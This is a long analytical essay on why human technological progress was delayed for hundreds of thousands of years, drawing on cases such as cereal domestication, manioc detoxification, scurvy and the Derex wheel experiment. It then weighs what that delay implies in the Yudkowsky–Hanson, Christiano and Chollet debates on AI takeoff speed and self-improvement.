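*The cultural niche* (Boyd, Richerson and Henrich, 2011) gives the example of Sir John Franklin's expedition, the best equipped in the history of British polar exploration. In 1846 the ice trapped it at King William Island in the Canadian Arctic, where the Netsilik Inuit had lived for almost a thousand years. Franklin's men had about two years to learn how to live there, and all of them died. The Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the island from 1903. He asked the Netsilik to teach him to make skin clothing and hunt seals,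 and his crew survived. The comparison is a little unfair to Franklin's men, because more than a hundred sailors are much harder to feed than a small band of hunters.

In the 1820s an epidemic among the Polar Inuit of north-west Greenland killed the older people who could make kayaks, bows and fishing spears. The survivors remembered these tools but couldn't recreate them, and they went without for about 40 years, until Inuit from Baffin Island arrived and showed them how.

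### How long cereals took to hold their seed

When wild wheat or barley ripens, the ear breaks apart and scatters its seed. In domesticated cereals, a mutation keeps the ear whole until someone threshes it. A wild plant with this mutation leaves few offspring, but people who harvest ripe ears collect a disproportionate amount of its grain, because much of the other plants' grain has already fallen. If they sow some of what they collect, the mutation becomes more common without anyone intending it.

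In south-western Asia, people were probably cultivating cereals soon after 9700 BCE. According to *Developmental plasticity under human management shaped cereal evolution prior to domestication*, larger grains appeared first, and ears that held their seed became dominant only between 7500 and 6300 BCE. These cereals live for one year, so the change took roughly 2,200 to 3,400 harvests, or about 90 to 140 human generations. *On the Origins and Dissemination of Domesticated Sorghum and Pearl Millet* reports that both traits took 3,000 to 4,000 years to evolve in wheat and barley.

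The domestication of rice in China took almost 5,000 years, but it could have happened much faster. *New evidence for rice harvesting in the early Neolithic Lower Yangtze River* cites simulations in which harvesting with sickles completes the change within two centuries. The gap could come from how strongly each harvest favors plants that hold their seed. Suppose one plant in a million does so, and each round of harvesting and sowing multiplies the ratio of these plants to ordinary ones by 1.1. They make up half the crop after about 145 harvests. If the ratio grows by only 0.5% a year, it takes about 2,770 harvests, which is closer to what archaeologists find. At that rate, a farmer who began with the mutation in 10% of her plants would have it in 11.4% after 30 harvests, a change she could hardly notice.

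The same paper suggests why the advantage was so small. Early rice growers may not have saved seed from late harvests, when more of the remaining grain came from plants that didn't drop their grain, and they may have grown their crop too close to wild rice. They also had plenty of wild food, so they had little reason to hurry.

Most specialists think people domesticated grain without intending to. *Commensal domestication pathways amongst plants* reports that this was probably the case, but that people more likely chose fruit trees deliberately for size and taste. *When half is more than the whole* disputes the evidence that people domesticated wheat slowly and partly unconsciously. It questions how archaeologists classify broken and unbroken ears, and treats larger seeds as an improvement that came after domestication.

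If the usual account is right, the pace of the seasons explains very little of the 3,000 years. Someone who picked out a single plant that held its seed, and sowed its grain well away from the others, could have had a field of such plants within a decade. If each plant gave 20 seeds for sowing, one plant would have more than three million descendants after five harvests. It took so much longer because nobody knew what to look for, or had much reason to look.

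### A poison that acts slowly

Manioc, also called cassava, is a starchy root that people in South America domesticated 8,000 to 10,000 years ago. Its bitter varieties grow well in poor soil, and their poison keeps insects away. According to *Konzo*, the root stores a compound called linamarin, and when something damages the cells, an enzyme breaks the compound down and releases cyanide. Grating the root therefore starts to remove the poison. Cooking fresh roots is much less effective, probably because heat disables the enzyme. According to *Evaluation of the health risks related to the presence of cyanogenic glycosides*, boiling, baking or frying them usually leaves at least half of the cyanide.

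The Tukanoans of the Colombian Amazon grow mainly bitter manioc, although they could grow safer kinds. Wilson and Dufour (2002) suggest in *Why “Bitter” Cassava?* that they do so partly because it reliably yields more. Tukanoan women scrape, grate and wash the roots to separate the liquid from the fibre and starch. They boil the liquid into a drink and leave the solids for two days before baking them into bread.

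The University of Notre Dame's *How should people approach traditions?* reprints Henrich's argument that one person would struggle to discover how to process manioc safely. Boiling removes the bitter taste and prevents immediate sickness, so a woman who only boiled it would think it was safe. She would also save time, since the full process takes Tukanoan women about a quarter of the day. Years later her family might develop goitre or leg paralysis, but they would have no reason to suspect a food they had always eaten. Henrich calls such methods causally opaque because the people who use them can't tell what each step does. He thinks the methods survive because people trust tradition more than their own judgement.

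Mercier and Morin, in *Blind imitation or a matter of taste?*, agree that culture preserved a technique one person would have struggled to invent, but doubt that this required blind trust. The laborious early steps have obvious benefits. The two-day wait takes time but no effort, so they asked the anthropologist Darna Dufour, whose measurements Henrich had used, whether it improved the bread. She replied that it gave the bread a more sourdough taste and a better texture, and that people often commented on how well a woman made her bread. Mercier and Morin admit that the Tukanoans may have learned to like the taste because their bread had always been made that way. They suggest testing whether people from other cultures like it too.

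If they are right, people could taste the result right away, and it happened to come with a benefit that took longer to appear. In either account, people didn't need to work out that the bread could contain a slow poison.

People in West Africa have had manioc for more than 400 years, but outbreaks of cyanide poisoning still occur in Africa, especially where the crop is new. Some cause konzo, a sudden and permanent paralysis of the legs. *Children’s cognitive impairment associated with cassava cyanide* describes an effect that no parent could discover by watching one child. In affected areas of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, children do worse on cognitive tests even if they don't have konzo.

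Hunger can cause outbreaks even where people know how to process cassava. In a comment on Mercier and Morin's essay, a reader quotes the physician Hans Rosling, who investigated an epidemic of paralysis in 1981. Everyone there knew that cassava roots needed three days of processing. But the harvest had failed, the price of processed cassava was very high, and farmers who had sold all of theirs were so hungry that they ate roots straight from the field.

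### Scurvy from Lind to vitamin C

Scurvy was a much easier disease to experiment on because a cure works within days. It killed sailors who went for months without fresh food. *Vitamin C and Its Role in Periodontal Diseases* reports that Vasco da Gama's crew bought oranges on the coast of Africa in April 1498 and that, according to the record of the voyage, all the sick had recovered six days later. According to *Scurvy*, the military doctor Johann Kramer advised ships in 1735 to carry sauerkraut and to take men with scurvy to Portugal for orange juice.

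In 1747 the naval surgeon James Lind tested six remedies on 12 sick sailors aboard HMS *Salisbury*. *Real World Evidence Versus Randomised Controlled Trials* describes how he divided the men into pairs and gave each pair a different remedy: cider, sulphuric acid mixed with alcohol, vinegar, seawater, oranges and lemons, or a paste of garlic, mustard seed and other ingredients. The two who ate the fruit recovered within six days, and Lind put them to work nursing the others.

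The Royal Navy did not issue lemon juice regularly until 1795, 48 years after the trial. Lind had made matters worse by recommending a concentrate made by heating the juice, which destroys much of the vitamin C. In the 1780s Gillespie, in *Observations on the Putrid Ulcer*, was still urging the navy to carry preserved lime or lemon juice instead of malt or "stinking" sauerkraut. He had seen more than 1,200 gallons of lime juice on a captured Dutch ship, and had heard that every Dutch trading post on the Guinea coast had to send some home each year.

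Even after the navy adopted citrus juice as a cure for scurvy, nobody knew why it worked. *Causality and scientific explanation of artificial intelligence systems in biomedicine* lists questions that kept the remedy in dispute for more than a century, including why juice stopped working after it was boiled or stored in contact with copper, and why lemons worked better than limes. In the nineteenth century the navy replaced Mediterranean lemons with West Indian limes, which contain much less vitamin C. The change was sensible if people thought the juice worked because it was acidic.

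Polar voyages added to the confusion about scurvy. *Naval Hygiene and Scurvy*, a notice from 1859, praises a ship's surgeon whose crew had stayed free of scurvy in the Arctic for two years and nine months. It credits measures including dry decks, flannel worn next to the skin, daily sea bathing and cheerfulness, and recommends a band to keep crews cheerful. Because the crew did all of these things at once, no one could tell from the voyage which of them mattered. *The Lime-Juice Ration* (1900) calls the belief that vegetable food and lime juice had beaten scurvy "an article of medical faith".

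In 1907 the Norwegian researchers Axel Holst and Theodor Frølich found that guinea pigs could get scurvy, unlike rats, which make their own vitamin C. Researchers could now test foods on animals, and by 1932 chemists had isolated the vitamin and identified it as the substance that prevents the disease.

Vitamin C was identified 185 years after the 1747 scurvy trial, which took six days, so slow experiments explain very little of the wait. The navy was slow to act on good evidence, and doctors didn't know which differences between juices mattered. Better reasoning would have helped with both problems, but nobody in 1747 could have deduced the existence of vitamin C by reasoning alone. Finding it took chemical methods that didn't yet exist and the luck of choosing the right animal for experiments.

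### Improving a wheel without understanding it

People seem to have developed very good techniques for cereals and manioc without knowing why they worked. Researchers disagree about whether that was normal. Pinker (2010), in *The cognitive niche*, argues that human intelligence is an adaptation to a way of life based on knowledge and cooperation. In his view, people use mental models of cause and effect to invent tools, traps and weapons, then improve them by seeing what happens. He also attributes the detoxification of plants to reasoning, while Henrich denies that reasoning explains how people learned to detoxify manioc.

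Boyd and colleagues think technology can improve with much less understanding. Designing a good bow from nothing is very hard, but if a bow already works fairly well, about half of very small changes will make it better. Someone who copies the best hunter's bow may copy its thickness, taper and stringing when only the stringing matters. Their own bow still improves, because they have copied the useful feature along with the useless ones.

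In an experiment published in 2019, Maxime Derex and colleagues tested this idea with French students. The students tried to make a wheel roll faster down a one-metre sloping track. The wheel had four spokes, each with a weight that could slide towards or away from the centre. The students took part in chains of five, and each student had five attempts. Everyone after the first student in a chain saw the previous student's last two designs and how fast they had gone.

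There were 14 such chains. On their final attempts, the first students in the chains averaged a speed equivalent to about 29 seconds for the metre, and the fifth students about 25 seconds. The best possible design took about 23 seconds. After their attempts, the students predicted which wheel would be faster in each of ten pairs. The first students got an average of 4.6 right and the fifth students 4.5, so their measured understanding had not improved along with the wheel.

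In another 14 chains, students could also pass on a written theory. Their wheels improved at about the same rate as those in the other chains. A wheel's performance depends on how close the weights are to the centre and where the wheel's overall centre of mass is at the start. Of the 56 students who inherited a theory, only six got one that covered both factors. Students who inherited a theory about one factor understood that factor better but the other worse, apparently because they had mostly stopped trying designs that would have revealed the other factor's effect.

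#### Objections to the experiment

In *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel*, François Osiurak and his colleagues in Lyon describe a problem with the quiz. One of the three possible answers, that there was no difference between the two wheels, was always wrong. Students who expected each answer to be correct equally often would have lost about a third of the marks. The researchers repeated the experiment with longer tests that left out this option, and added a group who never used the wheel. This time, understanding rose along with the wheel's speed.

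In *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*, Högberg, Lombard and colleagues (2024) repeated the wheel experiment with 90 people in Gothenburg. Participants' written theories improved over the first four generations, and better theories went with faster wheels. Scores on the original quiz were not related to either the quality of the theories or the speed of the wheels. Högberg and colleagues concluded that the quiz tested whether people could compare wheels, but participants had practised building them. They also doubt that we can learn much about the Pleistocene from the experiment, because participants set the weights on a computer and many didn't at first notice the real wheel in front of them.

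These results weaken the claim that understanding stayed the same, but they don't show that better understanding made the wheels faster. People later in a chain had seen better designs, which would have helped them write better theories. In the original experiment, passing on theories made no clear difference to the wheels' speed. But Derex and his colleagues acknowledged that their students hadn't searched at random. The students mostly tried sensible designs, which probably sped up the improvement.

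Osiurak and Reynaud (2020), in *The elephant in the room*, make a similar point about trial and error in general. They agree that nobody could work out everything needed to survive in a given place, but they think everyone is clever enough to learn each piece of it and sometimes improve it. They cite experiments in which chains of people built wire towers or paper aeroplanes, and how much the towers and aeroplanes improved depended most on how well the people could reason about physical objects. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* adds that people need to know why a technique works when their materials or surroundings change.

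The history of the kayak rudder in West Greenland gives some support to both sides, because a hunter reasoned his way to roughly the right idea but it took an accident to make it useful. Boyd and colleagues describe how Inuit hunters who had recently acquired guns couldn't fire them from a kayak, because it veered off course when they stopped paddling. In 1824 a well-known hunter named Jens Reimer tried trailing a line behind his boat, then attached a wooden plate to the stern, like the rudder of a European ship. The plate was noisy and tended to come loose. Younger hunters copied it badly and hid their crude versions below the waterline out of embarrassment, where the plates turned out to work. Further improvements took another 50 years.

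### From farming to industry

Human brains changed little in the nearly 12,000 years between the first farms and the first factories. On Kremer's account, population growth alone should have sped up invention, but people also developed better ways to record, test and share what they found.

Writing let knowledge outlive everyone who had learned it, but it was not enough to produce industry, which came some 5,000 years later. In the seventeenth century, instruments began to reveal causes that nobody could have seen before. Microscopes showed living things too small for the naked eye, and barometers measured air pressure.

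Controlled experiments let people learn more from each season, even if crops grew no faster and farmers were no cleverer. Suppose harvests vary by about 20% from year to year, and a new way of sowing raises them by 5%. A village that uses the old method for some years and then the new one would need about 128 harvests with each to be reasonably sure of the difference, or 256 years in all. If it uses both methods each year on neighbouring plots, the weather affects both alike. If chance then makes each plot's harvest vary by only about 5%, eight harvests are enough. With eight pairs of plots, the village could have its answer after one harvest.

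The economic historian Joel Mokyr thinks changes in knowledge like these explain why industrial progress continued. In *The Gifts of Athena* (2002), he distinguishes knowing how to do something from knowing why it works. He argues that before about 1750, people often used techniques without knowing much about why they worked, so they improved them for a while and then got stuck. They couldn't tell which changes were promising, and they wasted effort on impossible goals. In the eighteenth century, scientific societies, journals and encyclopedias made explanations easier to find, and craftsmen and scholars learned more from one another. Mokyr accepts that many early machines, particularly in textiles, owed little to science. But he claims that without a growing understanding of nature, progress would have stopped after the first wave of inventions, as it had after earlier waves.

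Robert Allen, another economic historian, gives more weight to prices. In *The British Industrial Revolution in Global Perspective* (2009), he argues that British wages were high and coal was cheap, so machines that replaced workers and burned fuel were worth inventing there. A spinning machine that paid for itself in England might lose money in France or India, where labour cost less. On this view, people elsewhere were just as capable of inventing such machines but had less reason to. Jane Humphries and Benjamin Schneider later found that English women who spun by hand earned very little, which weakens Allen's case for the spinning machines in particular.

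Allen's explanation better accounts for where industry began, and Mokyr's for why it kept going. Neither requires people to have become more intelligent. The steam engine needed both cheap fuel and new knowledge. Thomas Newcomen's engine of 1712 burned so much coal that it was useful mainly at coal mines, where fuel cost almost nothing. It worked by letting air pressure push down a piston, an idea that Allen himself traces to the scientific discoveries of the previous century.

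## How defenders of steep returns explain the delay

The people who built the first factories were about as intelligent as the first farmers but far more powerful. Defenders of steep returns to intelligence therefore have to explain how intelligence could be the source of human power when so much of that power came without any increase in intelligence. Some of their replies support the claim that returns are steep. Others show only that the delay is poor evidence about returns, which isn't enough to establish that claim.

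Much of the discussion goes back to 2008, when Hanson and Yudkowsky argued in blog posts about whether an AI system could improve itself so quickly that it would overtake everyone else. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts.

### The delay by evolution's clock

Yudkowsky regards natural selection and human thought as two ways of finding rare useful designs among a vast number of useless ones. Natural selection takes hundreds of generations to do anything and millions of years to produce a complex new design, whereas a programmer can design a machine with a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon.

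He presented the contrast as a dialogue between two observers who have watched life on Earth from the beginning and have just noticed humans. The Believer predicts that humans will design complex machines within centuries. The Skeptic points out that so far they have made hand axes, which hardly compare with a dividing cell. The Believer answers that they have only just started using language and building on one another's ideas. Later the Believer guesses that the first machines as complicated as cells might appear as little as a million years after the invention of an exact way to store information. If writing counts as that invention, about 5,000 of those years have passed.

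Defenders of steep returns argue that 300,000 years is a very short time compared with the history of life, which began about 3.8 billion years ago. If we compress that history into a single year, anatomically modern humans appear about 40 minutes before midnight on the last day, and the first farms about 100 seconds before midnight.

But any forecast we draw from the delay depends on which stretch of the past we match to the roughly 70 years that researchers have been working on AI.

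| Period that 70 years of AI research stand for | Share taken up by the delay before farming | Equivalent delay for AI |
|---|---|---|
| All of life, 3.8 billion years | 0.008% | about two days |
| The human line since it split from chimpanzees, six million years | 4.8% | about three years |
| Anatomically modern humans, 300,000 years | 96% | about 67 years |

There is no good reason to prefer the top row. By the usual dating, natural selection had made most of its changes to the human brain before the delay began. Progress during the delay depended on population size, how well people copied one another, and the climate, none of which has much to do with the speed of natural selection.

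Some people who worry about AI expect a "sharp left turn", a sudden jump in what AI systems can do, because human abilities took off in such a tiny part of evolutionary time. The AI researcher Quintin Pope, in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that the human takeoff happened for reasons specific to evolution. Animals learn a great deal during their lives, but they can't pass it on through their genes, so nearly all of it is lost when they die. Humans took off once they could pass on what they had learned, because learning within a lifetime had always been much faster than natural selection. AI training doesn't lose what a system learns in this way, so developers can't produce a similar jump by fixing the problem.

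Yudkowsky had made the same observation about cats, which learn throughout their lives but pass none of it on. He agrees with Pope about what happened, but not about whether it could happen again.

Whether humans' rise to dominance was slow depends on what it is compared with, so the comparison with evolution somewhat weakens the delay as evidence against steep returns. It does not support steep returns, however, because a process can be thousands of times faster than natural selection and still take longer than recorded history.

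### Only just clever enough

The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggests in *Superintelligence* (2014) that humans are probably the least intelligent species that could have started a technological civilisation. Evolution raises intelligence in small steps, so the first species to pass the necessary level should be only slightly above it. We would expect such a species to start slowly, so we could learn little from the delay about a mind well above that level.

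Yudkowsky uses a nuclear reactor to show how much can depend on a threshold. In Chicago in 1942, the physicist Enrico Fermi and his team stacked uranium and graphite in layers. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that may split other atoms. The reaction grows if k, the average number of further splits that each split causes, is above 1, and dies away if k is below 1. Fermi correctly calculated that k would pass 1 between the 56th and 57th layers. When his team let the reaction run, k was 1.0006 and the reaction's intensity doubled every two minutes. Yudkowsky points out that with a k of 0.9994, which is only slightly lower, the reaction would have died away.

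A similar calculation shows how a species could be above the threshold and still seem to make no progress. Suppose each generation passes on k times as much useful knowledge as it received. After 12,000 generations, a k of 0.9999 would leave people with less than a third of their original knowledge. A k of 1.0001 would leave them with 3.3 times as much as they started with, and a k of 1.001 with about 160,000 times as much. If slightly better minds could raise k from 1.0001 to 1.001, returns to intelligence would be very steep.

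This reply would support steep returns if it were true, at least for minds near the threshold. In 2008 Yudkowsky took the sudden improvement of artefacts a few tens of thousands of years ago as slight evidence for a threshold. But the gradual African record that McBrearty and Brooks described makes that improvement look much less sudden.

The timing of farming is a bigger problem. Peoples whose ancestors had separated tens of thousands of years earlier began farming within a few thousand years of one another. If farming required a level of intelligence that humans had only just reached, natural selection would have had to bring each of them to that level separately and at nearly the same time. That would be a very unlikely coincidence, and the end of the ice age explains the timing without it.

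A defender can place the threshold earlier, so that humans already had minds just above it when they dispersed from Africa. But then we would expect farming to start at widely scattered dates on different continents. With a k of 1.0001, knowledge takes about 170,000 years to double. A people who knew 10% less than another would reach the same point about 26,000 years later, and separate peoples could easily differ by 10%. The actual origins of farming fall within about 7,000 years.

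Once the climate settled, several peoples independently went from foraging to farming in a few thousand years, so farming doesn't seem to have been at the very limit of human abilities. But it can't have been easy, because many peoples with suitable land never invented it. The evidence is consistent with a threshold that humans passed comfortably, but such a threshold can't explain why they were slow.

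### What growing brains show

Brains use a lot of energy, so natural selection favors larger ones only if they lead to more surviving offspring. In the 2008 dialogue, the Believer cites the steady growth of brains as a sign that evolution had not run into diminishing returns. The Skeptic replies that the growth was probably just due to sexual selection, in which a trait spreads because mates prefer it.

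Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, asks what return a mind gets from investing in better thinking. The same approach can be applied to brain size. Ape brains had millions of years to settle at the size where a little more brain would do as much harm as good. For them to start growing again, either the harm must have fallen, perhaps because food became easier to get, or the benefit must have risen. Yudkowsky favours the second explanation. He thinks improvements in how the brain worked made extra tissue more valuable, and the brain then grew to a new balance.

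Growth in brain size would be good evidence for steep returns if each increase made the next one more valuable, but brains could also have tripled in size while returns were diminishing. Suppose an ape has a brain of 400 cubic centimetres, and another 100 would lose it 1% of its offspring and gain it 1%, so the brain stays the same size. Then a change in the brain's wiring raises the gain from the next 100 to 3%. The 100 after that would add 2.8%, then 2.6%, and so on. The brain keeps growing, with each addition helping less than the one before, until it reaches 1,400 cubic centimetres, when another 100 would again gain only 1%. The tripling shows that something made brains more valuable at least once, but we can't tell from it whether this kept happening.

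Yudkowsky also argues that if each gain in intelligence were exponentially harder than the last, the later stages of human evolution should have taken far longer than the earlier ones. But the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus*, which walked upright but had a brain not much larger than an ape's, to *Homo erectus*. *Australopithecus* dates from roughly four million years ago, *Homo erectus* from two million and *Homo sapiens* from 300,000. The earlier step therefore took about 2 million years and the later one about 1.7 million.

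He calls this comparison incredibly oversimplified. One complication is that, according to *New report*, a summary of the paper, selection pressures were probably increasing over this period. Steady progress could then mean that each step was harder than the last. Yudkowsky reaches roughly the same conclusion after a more careful analysis, and the difficulty does seem unlikely to have risen exponentially.

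#### What fitness leaves out

Even if bigger brains brought rising returns, those returns were in fitness, or surviving offspring relative to everyone else's, rather than in power over the world. A person who outwits rivals for food or mates gains fitness, but the group as a whole may gain nothing. Yudkowsky's own guess about human evolution includes a stage like this, in which language led to politics and people benefited from outwitting one another.

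Yudkowsky also gives an example of how individuals can become fitter without their species becoming more successful. A new kind of wolf that uses 10% more energy than other wolves and is 20% better at hunting can replace them. But because each wolf now needs more food and the supply of prey is fixed, there will be fewer wolves in the end. He used the example to warn Hanson against measuring evolutionary progress by population, but it is an equally good reason not to measure a species' power by its brain growth. If people became cleverer mainly by competing with other people, brains could have grown for two million years without making the species any more dominant.

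The dates don't help his case either. Brains had reached today's size by about 300,000 years ago, so they had stopped growing by the time the delay began. Selection evidently favored larger brains during a period when human relatives had little effect on other large species, and human power then rose enormously without any further brain growth. Brains may have stopped growing because a baby's head has to pass through its mother's pelvis, rather than because the returns had run out. Even so, the fossil record of brain growth is weak support for steep returns to power, and it doesn't explain the delay.

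### Brains that nobody could improve

Yudkowsky also explains the delay more directly. People invented farming, science and computers, and each invention made further inventions easier, but people could not use these gains to enlarge their brains, speed up their neurons or improve the way those neurons worked. An AI system might be able to use its gains to improve its own intelligence.

As far as anyone can tell, human intelligence changed little during the delay. The delay therefore mostly shows what a fixed level of intelligence achieved as other things varied, which is a good reason not to treat it as a measurement of the returns to greater intelligence. But this doesn't show that the returns are steep, because improving a mind might yield very little.

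Yudkowsky describes three possibilities, again using k, but this time for how much further improvement each improvement makes possible. If k is below 1, the process fizzles. His example is a system whose gains rise only with the logarithm of its effort. With 1,000 units of effort, it gains about 6.9. Adding those 6.9 to its effort raises the next gain only to 6.91, and later gains are barely larger. If k is just above 1, AI speeds up the economy gradually, which he takes to be roughly Hanson's view. If k is well above 1, the system improves explosively, which is the case he defends.

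Human history can't show which of these is right, because nobody has yet raised their own intelligence and used the gain to raise it further. In 2008 Yudkowsky guessed that a series of drugs, each adding five IQ points, might shorten the world economy's doubling time to about seven years. Hanson estimated that it was doubling about every 15 years, so Yudkowsky's guess was that a modest rise in intelligence might roughly double the rate of growth. He did not say how he arrived at the figure.

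Hanson replied that a mind able to modify itself may not know which changes would be useful. His example was Douglas Engelbart, a computer pioneer who planned in the 1960s to build tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968 the team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, years ahead of everyone else. By the early 1970s Engelbart had lost most of his funding and the team had dispersed. Hanson concluded that a few key insights are not enough, because useful tools also depend on thousands of small improvements from a large community of makers and users.

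Yudkowsky thinks the comparison with Engelbart's team fails because their tools left their brains as they were. A computer mouse is nothing like a larger prefrontal cortex, the part of the brain most involved in planning. This distinction is reasonable, and he has shown that the delay doesn't count against his prediction, but it also means that no past case supports it.

### What natural selection was not selecting for

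People usually look for that evidence in the comparison with chimpanzees. Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, thinks the comparison shows much less than people assume. He argues for what he calls a slow takeoff, which is slow only compared with Yudkowsky's. He expects the world economy to double over some four-year period, growing about 19% a year, before it first doubles in a single year.

Natural selection did not favour chimpanzees for making technology, doing science or building up culture, because a chimpanzee's success depends mostly on other things. Simple changes might therefore have made chimpanzees far better at all three, but natural selection would not have favoured those changes. Once these abilities began to help survival and reproduction in the human line, they improved quickly. On this account, the leap from apes to humans looks abrupt because natural selection had begun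 to favour different abilities. AI developers are trying to make their systems useful from the start, so Christiano expects steadier progress in AI.

He adds that natural selection can't favour traits because they will help distant descendants. It also acts mainly on individuals, who gain very little from passing on knowledge that benefits the whole group. So even human minds are not designed for building civilisations. The 300,000 years they took to build one is weak evidence of how quickly a system could gain power when its makers have deliberately improved it for useful work.

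Christiano's argument rules out both the delay and the comparison with chimpanzees as evidence. If natural selection wasn't optimizing for technological ability in apes, the difference between apes and humans doesn't show how much ability a given increase in intelligence normally produces. A believer in steep returns who uses Christiano's argument to dismiss the delay also has to give up the standard evidence for steep returns.

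The argument also explains the leap better than the delay. It describes how certain abilities arose, but the delay came after people already had them. To explain the delay, we would have to add that humans remained poorly suited to invention. That is possible, since inventors gain little over others when everyone can copy them. Collins ran into the same problem with his model.

Richard Ngo's essay *Continuing the takeoffs debate* separates two claims in Christiano's argument. The first is that human progress would have been much less abrupt if natural selection had favoured cultural ability all along. The second is that AI developers will keep pursuing whatever makes their systems more capable. Ngo tests the first claim by asking whether simple changes would make chimpanzees much better at accumulating culture. He chose culture over science because nearly all intellectual work builds on other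 people's knowledge, and because primitive culture is easier to picture than primitive science.

The second claim is easier to doubt. Developers improve what they can measure and sell, so they could overlook a simple change that brings no benefit until a system is already good at something else. If somebody then found that change, the system's abilities might jump. Christiano's argument makes a repeat of the human leap less likely but doesn't rule it out.

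Christiano accepts that his argument is somewhat weaker when applied to differences between people. The mathematician John von Neumann had a brain of ordinary human size, and natural selection had shaped his ancestors for much the same things as everyone else's, yet he was vastly more inventive than most people. Such differences are probably better evidence for steep returns than the comparison with chimpanzees. But von Neumann had twentieth-century mathematics to work with. An equally gifted person born 50,000 years ago might have been the best tracker in a small band, and we would have no record of their talent.

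### Intelligence or shared culture

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares begin their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with a chapter about intelligence called "Humanity's Special Power". According to *Humanity's Special Power*, from the book's online supplement, the chapter covers what intelligence is, whether machines can have more of it than humans and whether there is a practical ceiling. A high ceiling would leave room for AI systems much cleverer than people, but it would not settle how soon they would become powerful, which is the question the delay raises.

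Hanson gives shared culture more of the credit. He counts three accelerations in human history, which came with the arrival of humans, farming and industry. As far as he can tell, they raised growth rates by similar amounts. If better brains mattered far more than anything people later learned, we would expect the arrival of humans to have raised growth rates far more than farming or industry did. He admits to knowing little about the earliest humans, and the population figures for that period are too poor to settle the point. He thinks that farming began when people had learned enough about plants and animals to live in one place, and that industry required networks of specialists, which were impossible until the economy was large and dense enough.

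Hanson argues that humans got so far ahead of chimpanzees because useful changes in the brain can't pass from one species to another. When some people took up farming or industry, by contrast, their neighbours could copy them, so the pioneers never got as far ahead. On this view, the enormous gap between humans and chimpanzees partly reflects the barrier between species, not just the benefits of a better brain.

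This is a good point about the size of the lead, but the barrier is partly a matter of intelligence. Chimpanzees have lived near humans for a very long time but learned almost nothing from them. As the Believer says in Yudkowsky's dialogue, explaining an idea to a chimpanzee takes more effort than anything the chimpanzee could give in return is worth. Someone who counts the ability to learn from others as part of intelligence can accept Hanson's account and still believe in steep returns.

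Yudkowsky admitted that he had not thought of farming when he was listing major innovations. He later called it a watershed, mainly because it led to writing and to people who could spend their lives on one subject. He doubted Kremer's assumption that a hundred times as many people do a hundred times as much useful thinking. *New report* mentions one of his reasons, a chess match in which Garry Kasparov beat "The World", a team of thousands of people who voted on each move over the internet. If numbers are a poor substitute for ability, a small population is a weaker explanation of the delay, and a great mind is worth more than Kremer's model allows. But chess players voting on a move don't divide the work the way a network of specialists does.

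#### Chollet and Yudkowsky

Chollet went further than Hanson in a 2017 essay against the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which an AI system repeatedly improves itself. He argued that most human intelligence lies outside the brain, in civilisation. As evidence, he pointed to reports of children who grew up in the wild. He said these children never develop human intelligence, even after they return to society. On his view, the delay is hardly surprising, since early humans had the brains but very little of the civilisation.

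Yudkowsky answered Chollet in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by his employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He pointed out that the visual cortex also develops badly if a child sees nothing, yet nobody concludes that the ability to see is stored in the surroundings. Human children used to always grow up among other people, so natural selection didn't favor brains that could develop without what those people reliably supplied. We therefore can't tell from neglected children how much of intelligence comes from culture, or whether a designer could build a mind that needed less culture.

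That answers the argument about children, but another of his examples supports Chollet. Yudkowsky imagines showing the design of an air conditioner to someone in 1517, who could not see that it would cool a house because they wouldn't know how the pressure and temperature of a gas are related. He uses this to show that a large difference in ability can look like magic, and says that the difference between humans and chimpanzees is similar but much larger. Yet people in 1517 had the same brains as people in 2017. They lacked the knowledge, equipment and institutions that people gained over the next 500 years, which is what Chollet means by civilisation.

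Yudkowsky's best example is the board game Go. Human players depend on teachers and centuries of recorded games, and even the most talented person could not reinvent all that knowledge alone. The program AlphaGo started from a large collection of human games. Less than two years later, its successor AlphaGo Zero started with no human games and surpassed human players after three days of playing against itself. Yudkowsky sees no sharp difference between this and what humans did, since human civilisation also had to teach itself.

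AlphaGo Zero is good evidence that a machine can do without an inherited culture in at least one field, and so that Chollet's point about civilisation is not universal. It is less clear that other fields are like Go. The program played millions of games in three days and could use the rules to determine the winner of each one immediately. A farmer who tried a new way of sowing had to wait until the harvest and might still misread the result.

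## Whether AI would repeat the delay

Early humans had to work out almost everything for themselves, much as AlphaGo Zero had to work out how to play Go. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, start with much more knowledge because developers train them on a large share of what people have written, including how to breed crops, prevent scurvy and run a controlled trial.

Early humans were also few, reproduced slowly, lost most of what they knew when they died, and copied one another inaccurately. These causes of the delay apply much less to AI, though some apply in a different form.

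### Copies and what they inherit

Training an AI system takes far more computing than running it. Holden Karnofsky's *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, published on Cold Takes, uses this difference to estimate how many copies of the first AI system with roughly human abilities could be run. It assumes that training the system would take 10³⁰ calculations and that running one copy would take 10¹⁴ calculations per second. The computing used for training could therefore run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years. It could instead run about 300 million copies for a year each, a number equal to 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population.

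Karnofsky adapted both numbers from a report that uses the brain as a guide to how much computing AI will need, but he assumes that running each copy takes a tenth as much computing as the report's central estimate. With that central estimate, the same computing would run about 30 million copies. But he says that using all of the report's central assumptions would give a larger number of copies than his.

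A new copy also needs no childhood, and its owners can start it as soon as they have a computer for it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that the computing available to run AI systems was growing about 2.5-fold a year, while the computing needed to run a system of a given ability was falling about tenfold a year. Together, these trends would multiply the number of copies by 25 each year. At that rate the AI population would quadruple in about five months, whereas the early human population took 290,000 years by Kremer's estimates. Such growth can't last, because it depends on new chips and enough electricity to run them.

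AI systems can lose knowledge even though a trained model is a file and so doesn't die. Most language models stop learning when their training ends, so anything a copy works out during a task is lost unless someone records it.

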